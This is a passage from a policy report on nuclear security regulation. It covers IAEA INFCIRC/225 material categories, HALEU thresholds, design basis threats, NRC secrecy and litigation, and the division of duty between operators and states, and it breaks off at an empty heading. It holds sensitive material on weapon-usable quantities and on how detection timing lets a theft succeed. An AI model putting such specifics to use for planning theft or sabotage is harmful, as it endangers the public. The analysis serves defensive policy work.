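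Departing from the wording of INFCIRC/225 can be legitimate, and it may produce better security than copying the text. Even the Convention's binding rules for transport allow some material to be stored in any area with "an equivalent level" of protection. But equivalence is hard to establish. The regulator would need to know how long a vault would delay an attacker and how quickly the police could arrive, and would have good reason to keep both figures secret. A careless regulator could also claim equivalence for a vault that nobody had tested, and a foreign government that had read only INFCIRC/225 could not tell the two claims apart.

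## Protection graded by the category of nuclear material

Fundamental Principle H of the Amended Convention sets out a graded approach, in which the strength of protection depends mainly on what is being protected and increases with the potential consequences of theft or sabotage. INFCIRC/225 applies this approach to theft through a published table of weights, but it leaves each state to set its own thresholds for sabotage.

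The IAEA's Implementing Guide on INFCIRC/225, No. 27-G, explains graded protection in terms of risk. The risk of theft depends on how likely someone is to try, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm would follow. The likelihood of an attempt is very hard to estimate, so planners may assume that one will happen. In the simplest version, the risk is then the chance of success multiplied by the harm. If one theft would do ten times as much harm as another, the state has to make it a tenth as likely to succeed to keep the risk the same.

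### The category table

The most serious harm that could result from a theft is a nuclear explosion, so the categories reflect how difficult it would be to make a bomb from the material. A material's category depends on its element, isotope and quantity, and on whether it has been irradiated in a reactor. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass. Uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs rely on, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

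The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the table in its export rules. For unirradiated material, the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* has these thresholds:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
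| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above natural but less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The uranium weights are for uranium-235 only, so at 20% enrichment the 5 kg threshold corresponds to 25 kg of uranium. Natural uranium and quantities below those in the table need only "prudent management practice", which is roughly the care an owner would take of anything else of similar value.

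Plutonium has lower thresholds than uranium because a bomb needs less of it. Ordinary power-station fuel is usually enriched to between 3% and 5%, and according to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in *Science*, it cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction at that level. A thief would have to enrich it further, which few countries can do. Even a warehouse full of fresh power-station fuel is therefore in Category III, the lowest category.

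The table leaves out some properties that would matter to a bomb-maker, such as dilution and chemical form. Plutonium spread thinly through a large mass of other material is harder to steal and takes more work to recover than the same weight of pure metal, but the table puts both in the same category. The IAEA guide acknowledges that this can lead to excessive protection. A state may take dilution and chemical form into account, as long as someone first evaluates their effect and documents the result.

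### What each category requires

The measures accumulate from Category III up to Category I, so a worker on the way to handle Category I plutonium would pass through all of them.

The first boundary surrounds the limited access area, where the operator controls who may enter. Category III material can be kept there, as long as the operator can also detect an intruder and send someone to respond.

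Category II material requires a protected area further in, with its own physical barrier and sensors to detect anyone crossing it. Guards are on duty 24 hours a day and search people, vehicles and packages. Staff in a central alarm station watch the sensors and cameras at all hours and can call for help.

The inner area is only for Category I material, and paragraphs 4.36 to 4.49 of INFCIRC/225 set out the additional measures it requires. It should have as few entrances as possible, and the operator should record who goes in. Barriers keep vehicles at a distance. Plutonium that nobody is using should be in a hardened room or enclosure with its own lock and alarm. While people are inside, the operator needs constant surveillance, for instance through a two-person rule, which requires a second authorized person who understands the work to be present. The alarm station needs backup arrangements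 so that an attacker cannot stop monitoring of the whole site by disabling one room. Mock assaults test whether the guards can stop a theft in time.

According to the IAEA guide, the category can also help determine how often inspectors visit. For Category I material, the state should base its requirements on a design basis threat, its official description of the attacker. For the lower categories, a regulator that prescribes specific measures can rely on a more general threat assessment.

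### Detection, delay and response

Fences, alarms and guards work only in combination. The IAEA defines detection as a process that begins when a sensor picks up a possible intruder and ends when someone has assessed the cause of the alarm. Delay is the time that barriers add to the intruder's task, on the way in or out. Response is the arrival of people able to stop the attack. The protection works if, after detection, the intruder needs more time to finish than the response force needs to stop them.

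Suppose a thief needs two minutes to get past the fence, three to break into the building, six to open the strong room and three to escape with the plutonium, 14 minutes in all. Staff take one minute to assess an alarm, and armed police then take nine minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence detects the thief at the start, the police arrive after ten minutes, while the strong room is still closed. If the first sensor is on the strong room door, the alarm sounds after five minutes and the police arrive after 15, one minute after the thief has escaped.

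The barriers and the police are the same in both cases. The only difference is that in one case, nobody knew about the theft until the thief was past the fence and the outer door, so the delay they caused was of no use. A site can often gain more from an earlier alarm than from a thicker door.

Response time also explains why sites in different countries differ under the same published rule. The IAEA's *Guidance and considerations for implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.3* (1997) describes the time state forces take to arrive as greatly affecting national practice. If the police in the example needed 30 minutes, they would arrive too late to protect the plutonium, even with the sensor on the fence. The operator would need much stronger barriers or an armed force on the site.

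### Two buildings and one thief

A category applies to a quantity of material, so someone has to decide which quantities to count together. Suppose an operator keeps 1.2 kg of plutonium in one building and 0.9 kg in another. Each stock is between 500 g and 2 kg, which makes it Category II. Together they come to 2.1 kg, which is Category I.

Paragraph 4.8 of INFCIRC/225 lets an operator protect parts of a site at different levels if the regulator agrees, but the regulator may also need to add up the material in several buildings. Under the IAEA guide, the whole 2.1 kg should have Category I protection if an adversary could take all of it in a single attack. If each building were counted separately, an operator could avoid the expense of an inner area by moving a few hundred grams next door, without making the theft much harder.

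The operator can argue for Category II by showing that one adversary is unlikely to reach both stocks. According to the guide, the regulator might accept that the buildings have separate protection systems, with guards able to deal with attacks on both, or that separate groups of employees control them, which limits what one dishonest employee could take. A careful regulator would want both arrangements, because separate protection systems do little against an employee with keys to both buildings, and separate staff do little against an armed gang.

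Mixed stocks are harder to add up because the thresholds differ. One method is to express each stock as a share of its Category I threshold and add the shares. For example, 1.2 kg of plutonium is 60% of the threshold, and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is 50%. The total is 110%, so this method would put the mixed stock in Category I. The IAEA offers formulas based on the table but lets each state choose its own method, so two states could put the same mixed stock in different categories.

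### Grading against sabotage

The table helps little against sabotage. Fresh highly enriched fuel is among the most attractive materials to thieves, but it gives off little radiation, so blowing it up would do limited radiological harm. After use in a reactor, the same fuel is difficult and dangerous to carry away, but a saboteur who dispersed it could contaminate a wide area.

States did not agree on a second table for sabotage when they wrote Revision 5, according to slides for a 2010 IAEA workshop. Each state instead sets two thresholds for the radiological consequences of sabotage. Consequences above the lower threshold are "unacceptable", and the operator must protect against them. Consequences above the higher threshold are "high", and the operator must identify the equipment and material whose sabotage could cause them and enclose these in "vital areas" inside the protected area. Even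 below the lower threshold, operators should control access to safety equipment. A state can define the thresholds by the amount of radioactive material released, the dose to a person at a certain place, or an event such as serious damage to the reactor core.

The two gradings can differ widely at a nuclear power station, where the fresh fuel may be only Category III but the control room and cooling pumps may need protection as vital areas. A saboteur also has a shorter task than a thief, because a saboteur does not need to escape. In the earlier example, the police had until the thief left with the plutonium, but to stop a saboteur they would have to arrive before the damage was done.

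Anyone who knows that a site holds 3 kg of plutonium can look up the protection it should have against theft. Sabotage has no common table, so to work out the protection required, an outsider would also need to know the state's thresholds and the results of its analysis of the site. A state could also set lenient thresholds to save its operators money. However, the consequences of sabotage depend on the reactor's design, the weather and how many people live nearby, so a table based on weight alone would be badly wrong for many sites.

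### Fuel that is dangerous to steal

The table allows a state to lower the category of irradiated fuel by one level while the fuel gives off more than 1 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) per hour at one metre without shielding. At that rate, a person trying to handle the fuel would begin to suffer serious health effects within an hour. For example, research reactor fuel that contained 6 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium would be Category I when fresh and could be Category II after use.

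Spent fuel from an ordinary power station is also Category II, although it was no higher than Category III when it went into the reactor. The reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium, typically about 1% of the fuel's weight. So 200 kg of spent fuel contains about 2 kg of plutonium, enough for Category I, but the allowance for radiation lowers it to Category II.

The allowance assumes that thieves will avoid harmful doses of radiation. The IAEA guide warns that some modern adversaries have shown they are willing to risk death and may not be deterred. The threshold is also set at the radiation level that makes handling the fuel harmful, which may be well below the level that would make it impossible. A thief who received a dangerous dose could still have time to load the fuel onto a truck, and accomplices could extract the plutonium later behind shielding.

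Radiation still makes the theft harder, because the thieves would need heavy shielding or have to work fast, and they would need special equipment to process the fuel. These obstacles are a reason to measure how long the radiation would delay a determined thief, but they do not justify an automatic reduction. Radiation also fades over the years, so fuel that qualified for the lower category when it left the reactor may later have to move back up.

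Revision 5 kept the allowance and added a caution about it. The reduction is optional, so a state that expects suicidal attackers can refuse it.

### Uranium just below 20%

The other hard case is high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which many designers of new reactors want as fuel. Kemp and colleagues define it as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, although some definitions start at 5%. Most designers favour 19.75%, just below the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

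A small difference in enrichment can put uranium in a different category. A store of 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% is Category I, but ten tonnes enriched to 19.75% is only Category II, even though it contains nearly two tonnes of uranium-235. The US rules have the same gap, because the NRC applies Category II requirements to 10 kg or more of uranium-235 at this enrichment and has no higher category for larger amounts.

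According to Kemp and colleagues, the gap is partly a historical accident. In 1954, after studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that no quantity of uranium enriched below 10% could be used in a weapon, but that a large enough quantity enriched to between 10% and 20% could. It therefore allowed only small exports of uranium in the higher range. After another study in the 1960s, the commission exempted all uranium enriched below 20% from its domestic security rules, whatever the amount. The reasons remain classified, but it probably did so in part because only research reactors used HALEU, in amounts too small for a weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once.

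The quantities are now much larger. A single new power reactor may need hundreds or thousands of kilograms. Nuclear News' *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* (May 2026) reported the transfer of 1.7 tonnes. The World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* describes plans to recover up to 22.8 tonnes from used fuel at one American site.

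Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred kilograms to a tonne of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to 19.75%, could produce an explosion at least as large as Hiroshima's. The weapon would be heavy, but a van or a boat could carry it. They propose limiting power reactor fuel to an enrichment below 10% or 12%, or giving Category I protection to quantities large enough for a weapon. In their account, Category II protection aims to detect a theft early, while Category I aims to prevent it.

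The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected the argument in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that making a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with certain fuels. It said the United States should not change the rules without other countries. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the case unconvincing. They want a risk-benefit assessment that includes the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology.

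The record of research reactors is weak evidence, because those reactors held small quantities that nobody considers dangerous. The society also relies on the IAEA's safeguards inspections, which do not stop a gang from stealing material. The society's better argument is that some fuels would take much more work to turn into a weapon than others, which a single threshold for all HALEU would ignore. The cost to reactor designers, which concerns Cosgrove and Read, is mainly an argument against banning higher enrichments. Reactors could still use 19.75% fuel under Category I protection, although their owners would have to pay for the guards.

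Lyman (2025), one of the five *Science* authors, proposes a middle course in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. HALEU would fall in Category I once it contained about 20 kg of uranium-235, which at 19.75% means roughly 100 kg of uranium. This seems the most reasonable of the proposals, since it keeps the logic of the table. Lyman cites public reports from US national laboratories that describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. If that is right, some quantity should qualify for the strictest protection. The 20 kg figure is much less certain. A higher threshold might be justified because a thief would need time to move such a heavy load, which gives the guards a better chance.

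The table is public, but outsiders cannot easily settle the number because much of the evidence, including some of the weapons physics behind the table, is secret. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) wrote that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had regularly evaluated HALEU in largely classified reports. At the time, the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, Maize wrote that the American nuclear industry pushed back against the idea.

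In February 2026, NTI proposed that the revised INFCIRC/225 define HALEU and explain how its protection should differ from that of other material. It also suggested that the IAEA set up a research project in which regulators, technical organisations and operators would work through scenarios of theft, diversion and sabotage for different enrichments, quantities and forms of fuel. The IAEA would use the results to revise the categories. This international approach would answer the American Nuclear Society's objection to unilateral action and could take account of the differences between fuels.

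NTI's proposal came late, however, only a year before drafting of Revision 6 is due to end in February 2027. The gaps that Lackner lists from the approved plan for the revision do not include the category table. The Convention also contains a category table, so a new threshold in the guidance alone would not match the treaty, and the 2005 Amendment showed how slowly the treaty changes.

National regulators can act sooner by requiring Category I protection for large stocks of HALEU. Kemp and colleagues quote a 2023 document in which the NRC acknowledged that HALEU may require supplemental security measures. But many of the countries considering their first reactors have little experience writing such rules, and they are the most likely to copy the IAEA's table unchanged.

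## The published rule and the secret description of the attacker

The protection a site needs depends on what it holds and who might attack it. A fence that stops a burglar may delay trained soldiers for only a few seconds. States therefore prepare two kinds of document about attackers. A threat assessment covers the motives, intentions and capabilities of everyone who might credibly attack the country's nuclear sites. The design basis threat covers only the attackers an operator must be able to defeat. Stronger attackers are mainly the state's responsibility.

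Paragraph 3.37 of INFCIRC/225 calls for a design basis threat for theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, published in 2021 as No. 10-G (Rev. 1), advises states to consider one for lesser targets too if they know of a group that intends to attack, or of a very capable group whose intentions are unclear. Poor intelligence is another reason to write one. Otherwise, the regulator can use a simpler "representative threat statement" to decide which measures to prescribe, without telling operators what threat it assumed.

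### From intelligence to a security plan

A threat assessment draws on intelligence services, police, the armed forces, customs, computer security specialists and the nuclear regulator. The IAEA guide lists 20 attributes to consider for each possible adversary. They include the group's size, weapons, explosives, money and knowledge of the site, its members' willingness to die, and the chance of help from an insider.

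The state then turns the assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks. A country's assessment might describe an armed extremist group, a rich smuggling gang and some protesters who climb fences.

1. **Screening.** Officials can drop the protesters if they have neither the ability nor the wish to cause serious harm. They should not drop the extremists because the site's present guards would defeat them, since an operator might later remove guards that the threat statement did not require.
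2. **Collating.** Officials sort the remaining adversaries into types and give each type a credible set of attributes. An attacker with the gang's money and the extremists' willingness to die may not exist.
3. **Adjusting for policy.** The state may assume a stronger attacker to allow for gaps in its intelligence, or a weaker one because of the cost of protection.
4. **Tailoring.** A reactor on the coast may have to prepare for an attack by boat.
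5. **Finalising.** Other authorities and affected parties comment, and the lead authority decides.

The guide includes a model statement, a table in which the state fills in the number of attackers, whether they are willing to kill, how they might arrive and what explosives they carry. The blank table is public, but the IAEA advises states to protect the completed version as sensitive information.

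Under performance-based regulation, the operator receives the completed statement and works out how such attackers might proceed at its own site. For each route, it estimates how long they would need to get through the barriers and how likely the sensors are to detect them. It then designs its defences and submits a security plan to the regulator, which evaluates whether the plan would work. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat periodically, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event changes it. A plan can therefore become inadequate even if nothing at the site has changed.

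### What the United States publishes

The NRC publishes a general description of the attacker in a binding regulation, 10 CFR 73.1. The regulation contains two design basis threats with almost the same wording. The sabotage threat applies mainly to power reactors and to fuel plants with Category I material, and the theft threat applies to those fuel plants. The table compares the text in the government's online edition (eCFR, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*) with the details that the NRC withholds.

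| Subject | In the public rule | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well-trained people, willing to kill or be killed, who may attack in one group or several | How many there are |
| Weapons | Suitable weapons, including automatic ones with silencers and long-range accuracy | The exact types and ammunition |
| Vehicle bombs | A bomb on land or water, possibly combined with an assault | The size of the bomb |

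The rule also covers cyberattacks and help from insiders, who may only supply information or may join in the violence.

The withheld details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which contain classified information and Safeguards Information. Safeguards Information is a legal category for unclassified details of nuclear security that could help an attacker, such as a site's security plan. A person generally has to pass a background check and need the information for a particular task to see it, as a plant's head of security would.

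The NRC still handles new guidance this way. According to its *Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), the agency withheld the full text of a document on security plans for facilities other than power reactors, published a redacted copy and let current and prospective licence holders request the full version.

The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the current rule, explains how the commission chose the number of attackers without revealing the number. Analysts studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also looked at attacks on guarded sites and at terrorists' training manuals.

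Some of the choices were matters of judgement. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and several members of the public wanted plants to prepare for a comparable number. The NRC disagreed, citing a government report that counted four separate hijackings. The FBI, however, had treated the attacks as one act by four coordinated teams. The same event could therefore justify planning for about five attackers or for 19, and outsiders cannot tell how much the choice between these counts affected the result.

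### Mock attacks

A security plan that looks sound can still fail if a guard takes the wrong position or a radio does not work. The NRC therefore tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team plays the attackers and both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition. A 2005 law requires these exercises at least every three years and requires them to simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable.

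The mock attackers study how the site plans to defend itself before choosing their tactics. According to the NRC, they may attack as one group if that gives them the best chance, or split up if the defence is weaker against several groups. Guards who prepared for only one of these tactics could lose.

The exercises are less realistic in other ways. The operator knows that one is coming, partly so that nobody mistakes it for a real attack, and its guards will be more alert than on an ordinary night. A good result also means only that the guards defeated the attackers they were told to expect. If the NRC had assumed too few attackers, a site could pass every exercise and still be poorly protected.

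### The British alternative

The United Kingdom publishes less about the attacker than the United States does. The government keeps its design basis threat classified, and the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 contain no list of attackers like the one in 10 CFR 73.1. The Office for Nuclear Regulation must approve each operator's security plan, and it publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge plans, which describe the results that security should achieve.

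Both approaches are compatible with INFCIRC/225, which calls for a design basis threat but not for publishing any of it. The British approach gives attackers fewer hints about which methods a site is not required to be able to stop. However, a British citizen who suspects that the government has left out a whole type of attack cannot check this in the regulations.

### The case for publishing half

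The argument for the American split is that general and specific information have different uses. Operators can learn from the general part what the law requires, and the public can object to those requirements. The specific part would be more useful to attackers, who could bring twelve people if they knew that a plant had prepared for eight.

The drafting of the 2007 rule supports the claim about public scrutiny. The NRC received 919 comments on its proposal, nearly all from people who had not seen the secret details. One commenter wanted the rule to deal with cyberattacks, and the final version listed them explicitly. Others noticed that the proposed rule described attackers operating as "one or more teams", which an operator might have read as permission to prepare for only one. They could find this problem without knowing the number of attackers. The NRC did not accept that the phrase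 was necessarily ambiguous, but it replaced it with a list of attack patterns and made clear that a site must be able to defend against each one.

The split also lets the NRC change the adversary characteristics documents after a threat review without amending the regulation, as long as the new details fit within the regulation's wording.

Some commenters called this flexibility secret rulemaking, since the NRC could change what plants had to do without telling the public. Industry groups wanted the rule to incorporate the secret documents by reference, so that operators would have a say in any change. The NRC refused, partly because incorporation might have forced it to disclose the documents. It argued that they were only guidance and that the public rule contained every legal requirement.

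The NRC's reply is not fully convincing. The rule's wording would fit five attackers or 15, and a plant that prepared for five would need a much smaller guard force. The secret number may legally be guidance, but it has a large effect on how well a plant is protected.

### Whether secrecy can hide a threat set to suit costs

Guards and barriers cost money, so operators have a reason to want a weak design basis threat. A regulator that wanted to help them could assume fewer attackers or a smaller bomb, and the public would not know. The IAEA guide advises states to weigh the benefits of a facility and the consequences of an attack against the cost of protection, and acknowledges that this might lead them to assume less capable attackers.

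American law is stricter in that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding how much security "adequate protection" of the public requires, although it may do so when it requires more than that. According to the NRC, the 2007 rule describes the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Critics object to the word "reasonably", because a larger force is usually possible if the owner pays for it.

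One reply is that people with clearance can check the secret details. Federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies reviewed the threat. The NRC also shared the draft documents with New Jersey, Illinois and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The institute had a practical reason to see them because it was helping operators plan their defences. But the companies that would pay for stronger security were then better informed than most of the people who would suffer if it failed. The NRC denied that it had received or considered any private comments on the rule.

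Legislators can also have the secret details examined. In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise its description of the attacker through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and large explosives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the secret details and reported in 2006. It found that the NRC's process was generally logical and that the number of attackers roughly matched what the commission's threat specialists had recommended. However, staff had changed some other recommendations after the industry objected to certain weapons. The NRC attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but the auditors concluded that the process made it appear that the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the description.

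This is good evidence for taking the objection seriously, though it does not prove that the NRC lowered the assumed threat to save money. It also shows that cleared auditors can tell the public about a possible problem without revealing the number of attackers or their weapons.

### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

The remaining reply is that courts can intervene. After the 2001 attacks, the NRC first strengthened the design basis threat through non-public orders in 2003. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian community group, sued because the commission had skipped the public procedure for changing a rule. The NRC then agreed to follow that procedure, which ended the case and led to the 2007 rule, the public half of the present arrangement.

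The two groups sued again, mainly because the new rule did not require plants to defend against attacks from the air. New York State brought a similar challenge. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both challenges by two votes to one in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

Public Citizen argued that limiting the threat to what a private force could "reasonably" handle was an unlawful way to save operators money. The court found no basis for this claim in the record. It accepted that the limit reflected the division of work between companies and the government, as well as practical concerns, such as the trouble a plant might have housing a private "standing army". The housing problem explains why no plant needs an army, but it does not help much with smaller choices. A plant that can house 20 guards can probably house 25, and the main difference is the cost.

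All three judges sided with the NRC on secrecy. Congress had authorised the commission to withhold Safeguards Information, so the commission could rely on it when making a rule. The challengers had cited cases in which agencies relied on ordinary facts they had not made public, but the court held that those cases did not apply.

Judge Thomas dissented on air attacks. The NRC had relied partly on its own unpublished studies, which found that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and cause a harmful release of radioactivity. Thomas pointed out that the studies in the court record, some of them commissioned by the NRC, had reached more worrying conclusions, and that the NRC had not mentioned them. The NRC also had not offered the judges its own studies for private review, even in redacted form. The majority held that the NRC could reasonably rely on other federal agencies to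 prevent most air attacks and on measures at the plants to limit the damage.

The case only weakly supports the claim that courts can correct a threat set too low. The judges were reviewing whether the NRC had acted reasonably, not setting the threat themselves, and they ruled without seeing studies that mattered to the dispute. They could have done more if they had read those studies in private. The challengers could also see from the public rule that air attacks were missing, and they could cite public studies of the danger. They would lack this advantage in a dispute about the number of attackers, because that number is secret and they would probably never find out if it were too low.

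### The rewriting of the American rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations to speed up the use of nuclear power. In February 2026 the NRC abandoned three planned rules that would have strengthened the protection of spent fuel and of an underground waste repository, citing the order among its reasons, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). In March 2026 the NRC added separate security requirements for plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules intended to suit many kinds of reactor.

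The largest change came on 23 June 2026, when the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed new rules for security and for the drug and alcohol testing of staff. The NRC said the proposal would replace decades-old prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies.

Critics saw the plan as an attempt to save money. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the 250-page plan would let owners dramatically weaken their defences. In September, Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) compared the commission's approach with the period before the 2001 attacks.

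The proposal was probably still pending in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The list of attackers in 10 CFR 73.1 was still in force in July.

Both sides could be partly right, because a measure that adds cost without improving security is worth removing. But outsiders can't easily tell which measures those are. They can at least read what a plant must install under a prescriptive rule. To judge a plant under a performance-based rule, they need to know whether it can defeat the assumed attacker, which depends on a threat statement and a plan that are both secret. The change would therefore make honest mock attacks and cleared reviewers more important.

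### A minimum threat for every state

INFCIRC/225 does not set a minimum for the attacker that states should assume. Two countries with similar stocks of plutonium could follow the same published measures, while one prepares for a single armed thief and the other for a trained team. NTI wants the IAEA's Implementing Guides to recommend a baseline for all nuclear power plants and Category I material. Protection would have to cover at least:

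- an insider whose job gives useful access;
- a "modest group" of outsiders with good training and weapons, who can split into two or more teams;
- cooperation between insiders and outsiders;
- evolving threats such as cyberattacks and drones;
- plausible capabilities and tactics that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

NTI would also have each state's design basis threat include the capabilities and tactics that adversaries have demonstrated in the country or nearby.

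The American rule already contains much of the baseline, including insiders, multiple groups of attackers and cyberattacks. The public text does not mention drones, although phrases such as "suitable weapons" might allow the secret details to include them. The proposal would probably matter more in countries that are writing their first design basis threat.

States with few known terrorists still have reason to meet the baseline, though they may object that it would make them pay for protection they do not need. Thieves can cross a border to reach a poorly guarded store, and recent intelligence is a weak guide to who might attack a reactor that will run for decades.

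A bigger weakness is that "modest" could mean four attackers or 12. NTI could hardly propose an exact number, because attackers would then know how many people to bring to any site that met only the minimum. The baseline would still rule out the worst omissions, such as a threat statement with no insider or only one attacker. Other governments would have to trust that a state had met the baseline, unless that state let someone see its secret statement.

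## Threats too strong for the operator and the role of the state

A beyond-design-basis threat is an adversary, such as a foreign army, that is stronger than the one a nuclear operator must be able to defeat. The state is mainly responsible for stopping such an adversary, with help from the operator. This arrangement works only if the state can supply what the operator lacks, which has not been the case at some sites since 2022.

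### Where the operator's duty ends

Each state has to choose a level of attacker capability above which the state itself is responsible for the response. The IAEA explains in its 2021 guide on threat assessment that an operator may lack the means to deal with very capable attackers.

Suppose a state's design basis threat is six armed attackers, but 20 trained fighters arrive. The guards do not have to beat them, but they could still raise the alarm and slow the attackers until soldiers come. Under the guide, the state should prepare for this with a contingency plan that it coordinates with the operator's own.

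Such plans can leave a gap. If the fighters could overpower the guards and leave with the plutonium in 15 minutes, soldiers based 40 minutes away would arrive too late. Stronger barriers might delay the fighters for longer, but the operator only had to design barriers against six people. The state could station soldiers closer or raise the number of attackers in the design basis threat. Both cost money, and if the state does neither, it is formally responsible for stopping the 20 fighters but has little ability to do so.

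The first edition of the guide, which the IAEA published in 2009 and has since replaced, was more explicit about the limits of protection. It described a ceiling above the design basis threat. The state would plan protection against threats up to the ceiling, but nobody would set aside resources for anything stronger. Against those threats a site would have only "some inherent protection", for instance from thick concrete installed in case of an accident. The 20 fighters would probably be below the ceiling, whereas in most countries a major power's air force would be above it. The 2021 edition does not mention a ceiling when it divides responsibility between the operator and the state, and it leaves everything above the design basis threat primarily to the state. That makes the state's responsibility appear to have no upper limit, although a small country still cannot defeat a large one's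 air force.

### What the state has to supply

Besides police and soldiers, the state supplies intelligence, because a company cannot tap phones or run informants. The IAEA wants authorities to have a way to pass threat information to operators when the danger changes quickly. It also suggests agreeing in advance on extra measures for each level of alert, so that an operator could, for example, double its patrols the same day without waiting for a new threat statement.

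Air defence is mostly the state's job too. The IAEA guide on INFCIRC/225 discusses "stand-off" attacks, in which the attacker strikes from a distance without having to get past the fence. Its examples are portable missile launchers and deliberate aircraft crashes. The state decides which of these attacks the operator must consider and is responsible for the rest.

If thieves escape with nuclear material, the operator can search the site and check its inventory, but only the authorities can search the rest of the country. The state also decides how well protection against theft must perform because, according to the IAEA guide, it must accept the remaining risk that the protection fails.

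### Turkey Point and the fear of Cuba

The American rule on enemy attack came out of a dispute over two reactors that Florida Power & Light applied to build in 1966 at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, should consider the danger from 1970 to 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, and not just the world situation in 1967.

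The licensing board let Siegel take part but asked the Commission whether enemy attack was relevant. The Commission told the board not to consider enemy attack. It had approved a proposed rule on the subject the day before the board heard arguments about the question.

The NRC rule 10 CFR 50.13, now titled *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, took effect in October 1967. Under the rule, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against such attacks, whether the enemy is "a foreign government or other person". The rule was still in force in December 2025.

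Siegel challenged both the construction permits and the rule. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld them. The Commission had given three reasons for its policy:

- Civilian companies could not accurately predict an enemy's methods or design defences against them.
- Defence was traditionally a job for the military, and all citizens shared the burden.
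- Much of the relevant information was classified or otherwise unavailable, and it was undesirable to discuss the rest in public hearings.

The judges decided only whether Congress had allowed the Commission to leave out the subject of enemy attack, and they found that it had. Congress expected applicants to prove a plant secure against their own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might use in 1984. The ruling therefore does not show that the armed forces could have protected Turkey Point. The board had stopped Siegel from questioning witnesses about enemy attack, so the judges had no evidence about it.

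The words "or other person" in the exemption became more awkward after 2001, because read literally they could cover a terrorist group at war with the United States and so free plants from much of the design basis threat. The NRC clearly does not apply them that way, since 10 CFR 73.1 requires plants to defend against well-trained attackers whoever sent them. The two rules are consistent only if the exemption depends more on the strength of the attack than on the identity of the attacker. The NRC still kept the old wording in 2007, when it added the same exemption to its rules for newer kinds of reactor licence and design approval.

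### Whether the line reflects capability or cost

An operator's duty to protect against the strongest threats is limited by what it can do. No electricity company could defeat an air force, and few governments would let one own anti-aircraft missiles. The Commission had good reason to call protection against every modern weapon impracticable.

For weaker threats, the limit of the operator's responsibility is mostly a choice, because an operator can usually hire more guards if someone pays for them. The IAEA advises states to consider cost and the effect on operations when they set this limit, and accepts that operators' knowledge of the expense may influence how duties are divided. The 2009 edition of its guidance acknowledged that this division may vary between states. If capability alone determined it, states with similar companies and facing similar weapons would have little reason to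 differ.

A state that provides armed protection can still charge the operator for it. In the United Kingdom, an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, guards civil nuclear sites, and the operators pay for it. The United States could similarly have charged Florida Power & Light for military protection. The Commission treated enemy attack as a risk shared by the whole nation, but a successful attack on Turkey Point would have hurt Miami far more than Seattle. The federal compensation scheme for nuclear accidents would not have spread the losses more evenly because, as the court noted, it excluded claims arising from an act of war.

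### Hijacked aircraft

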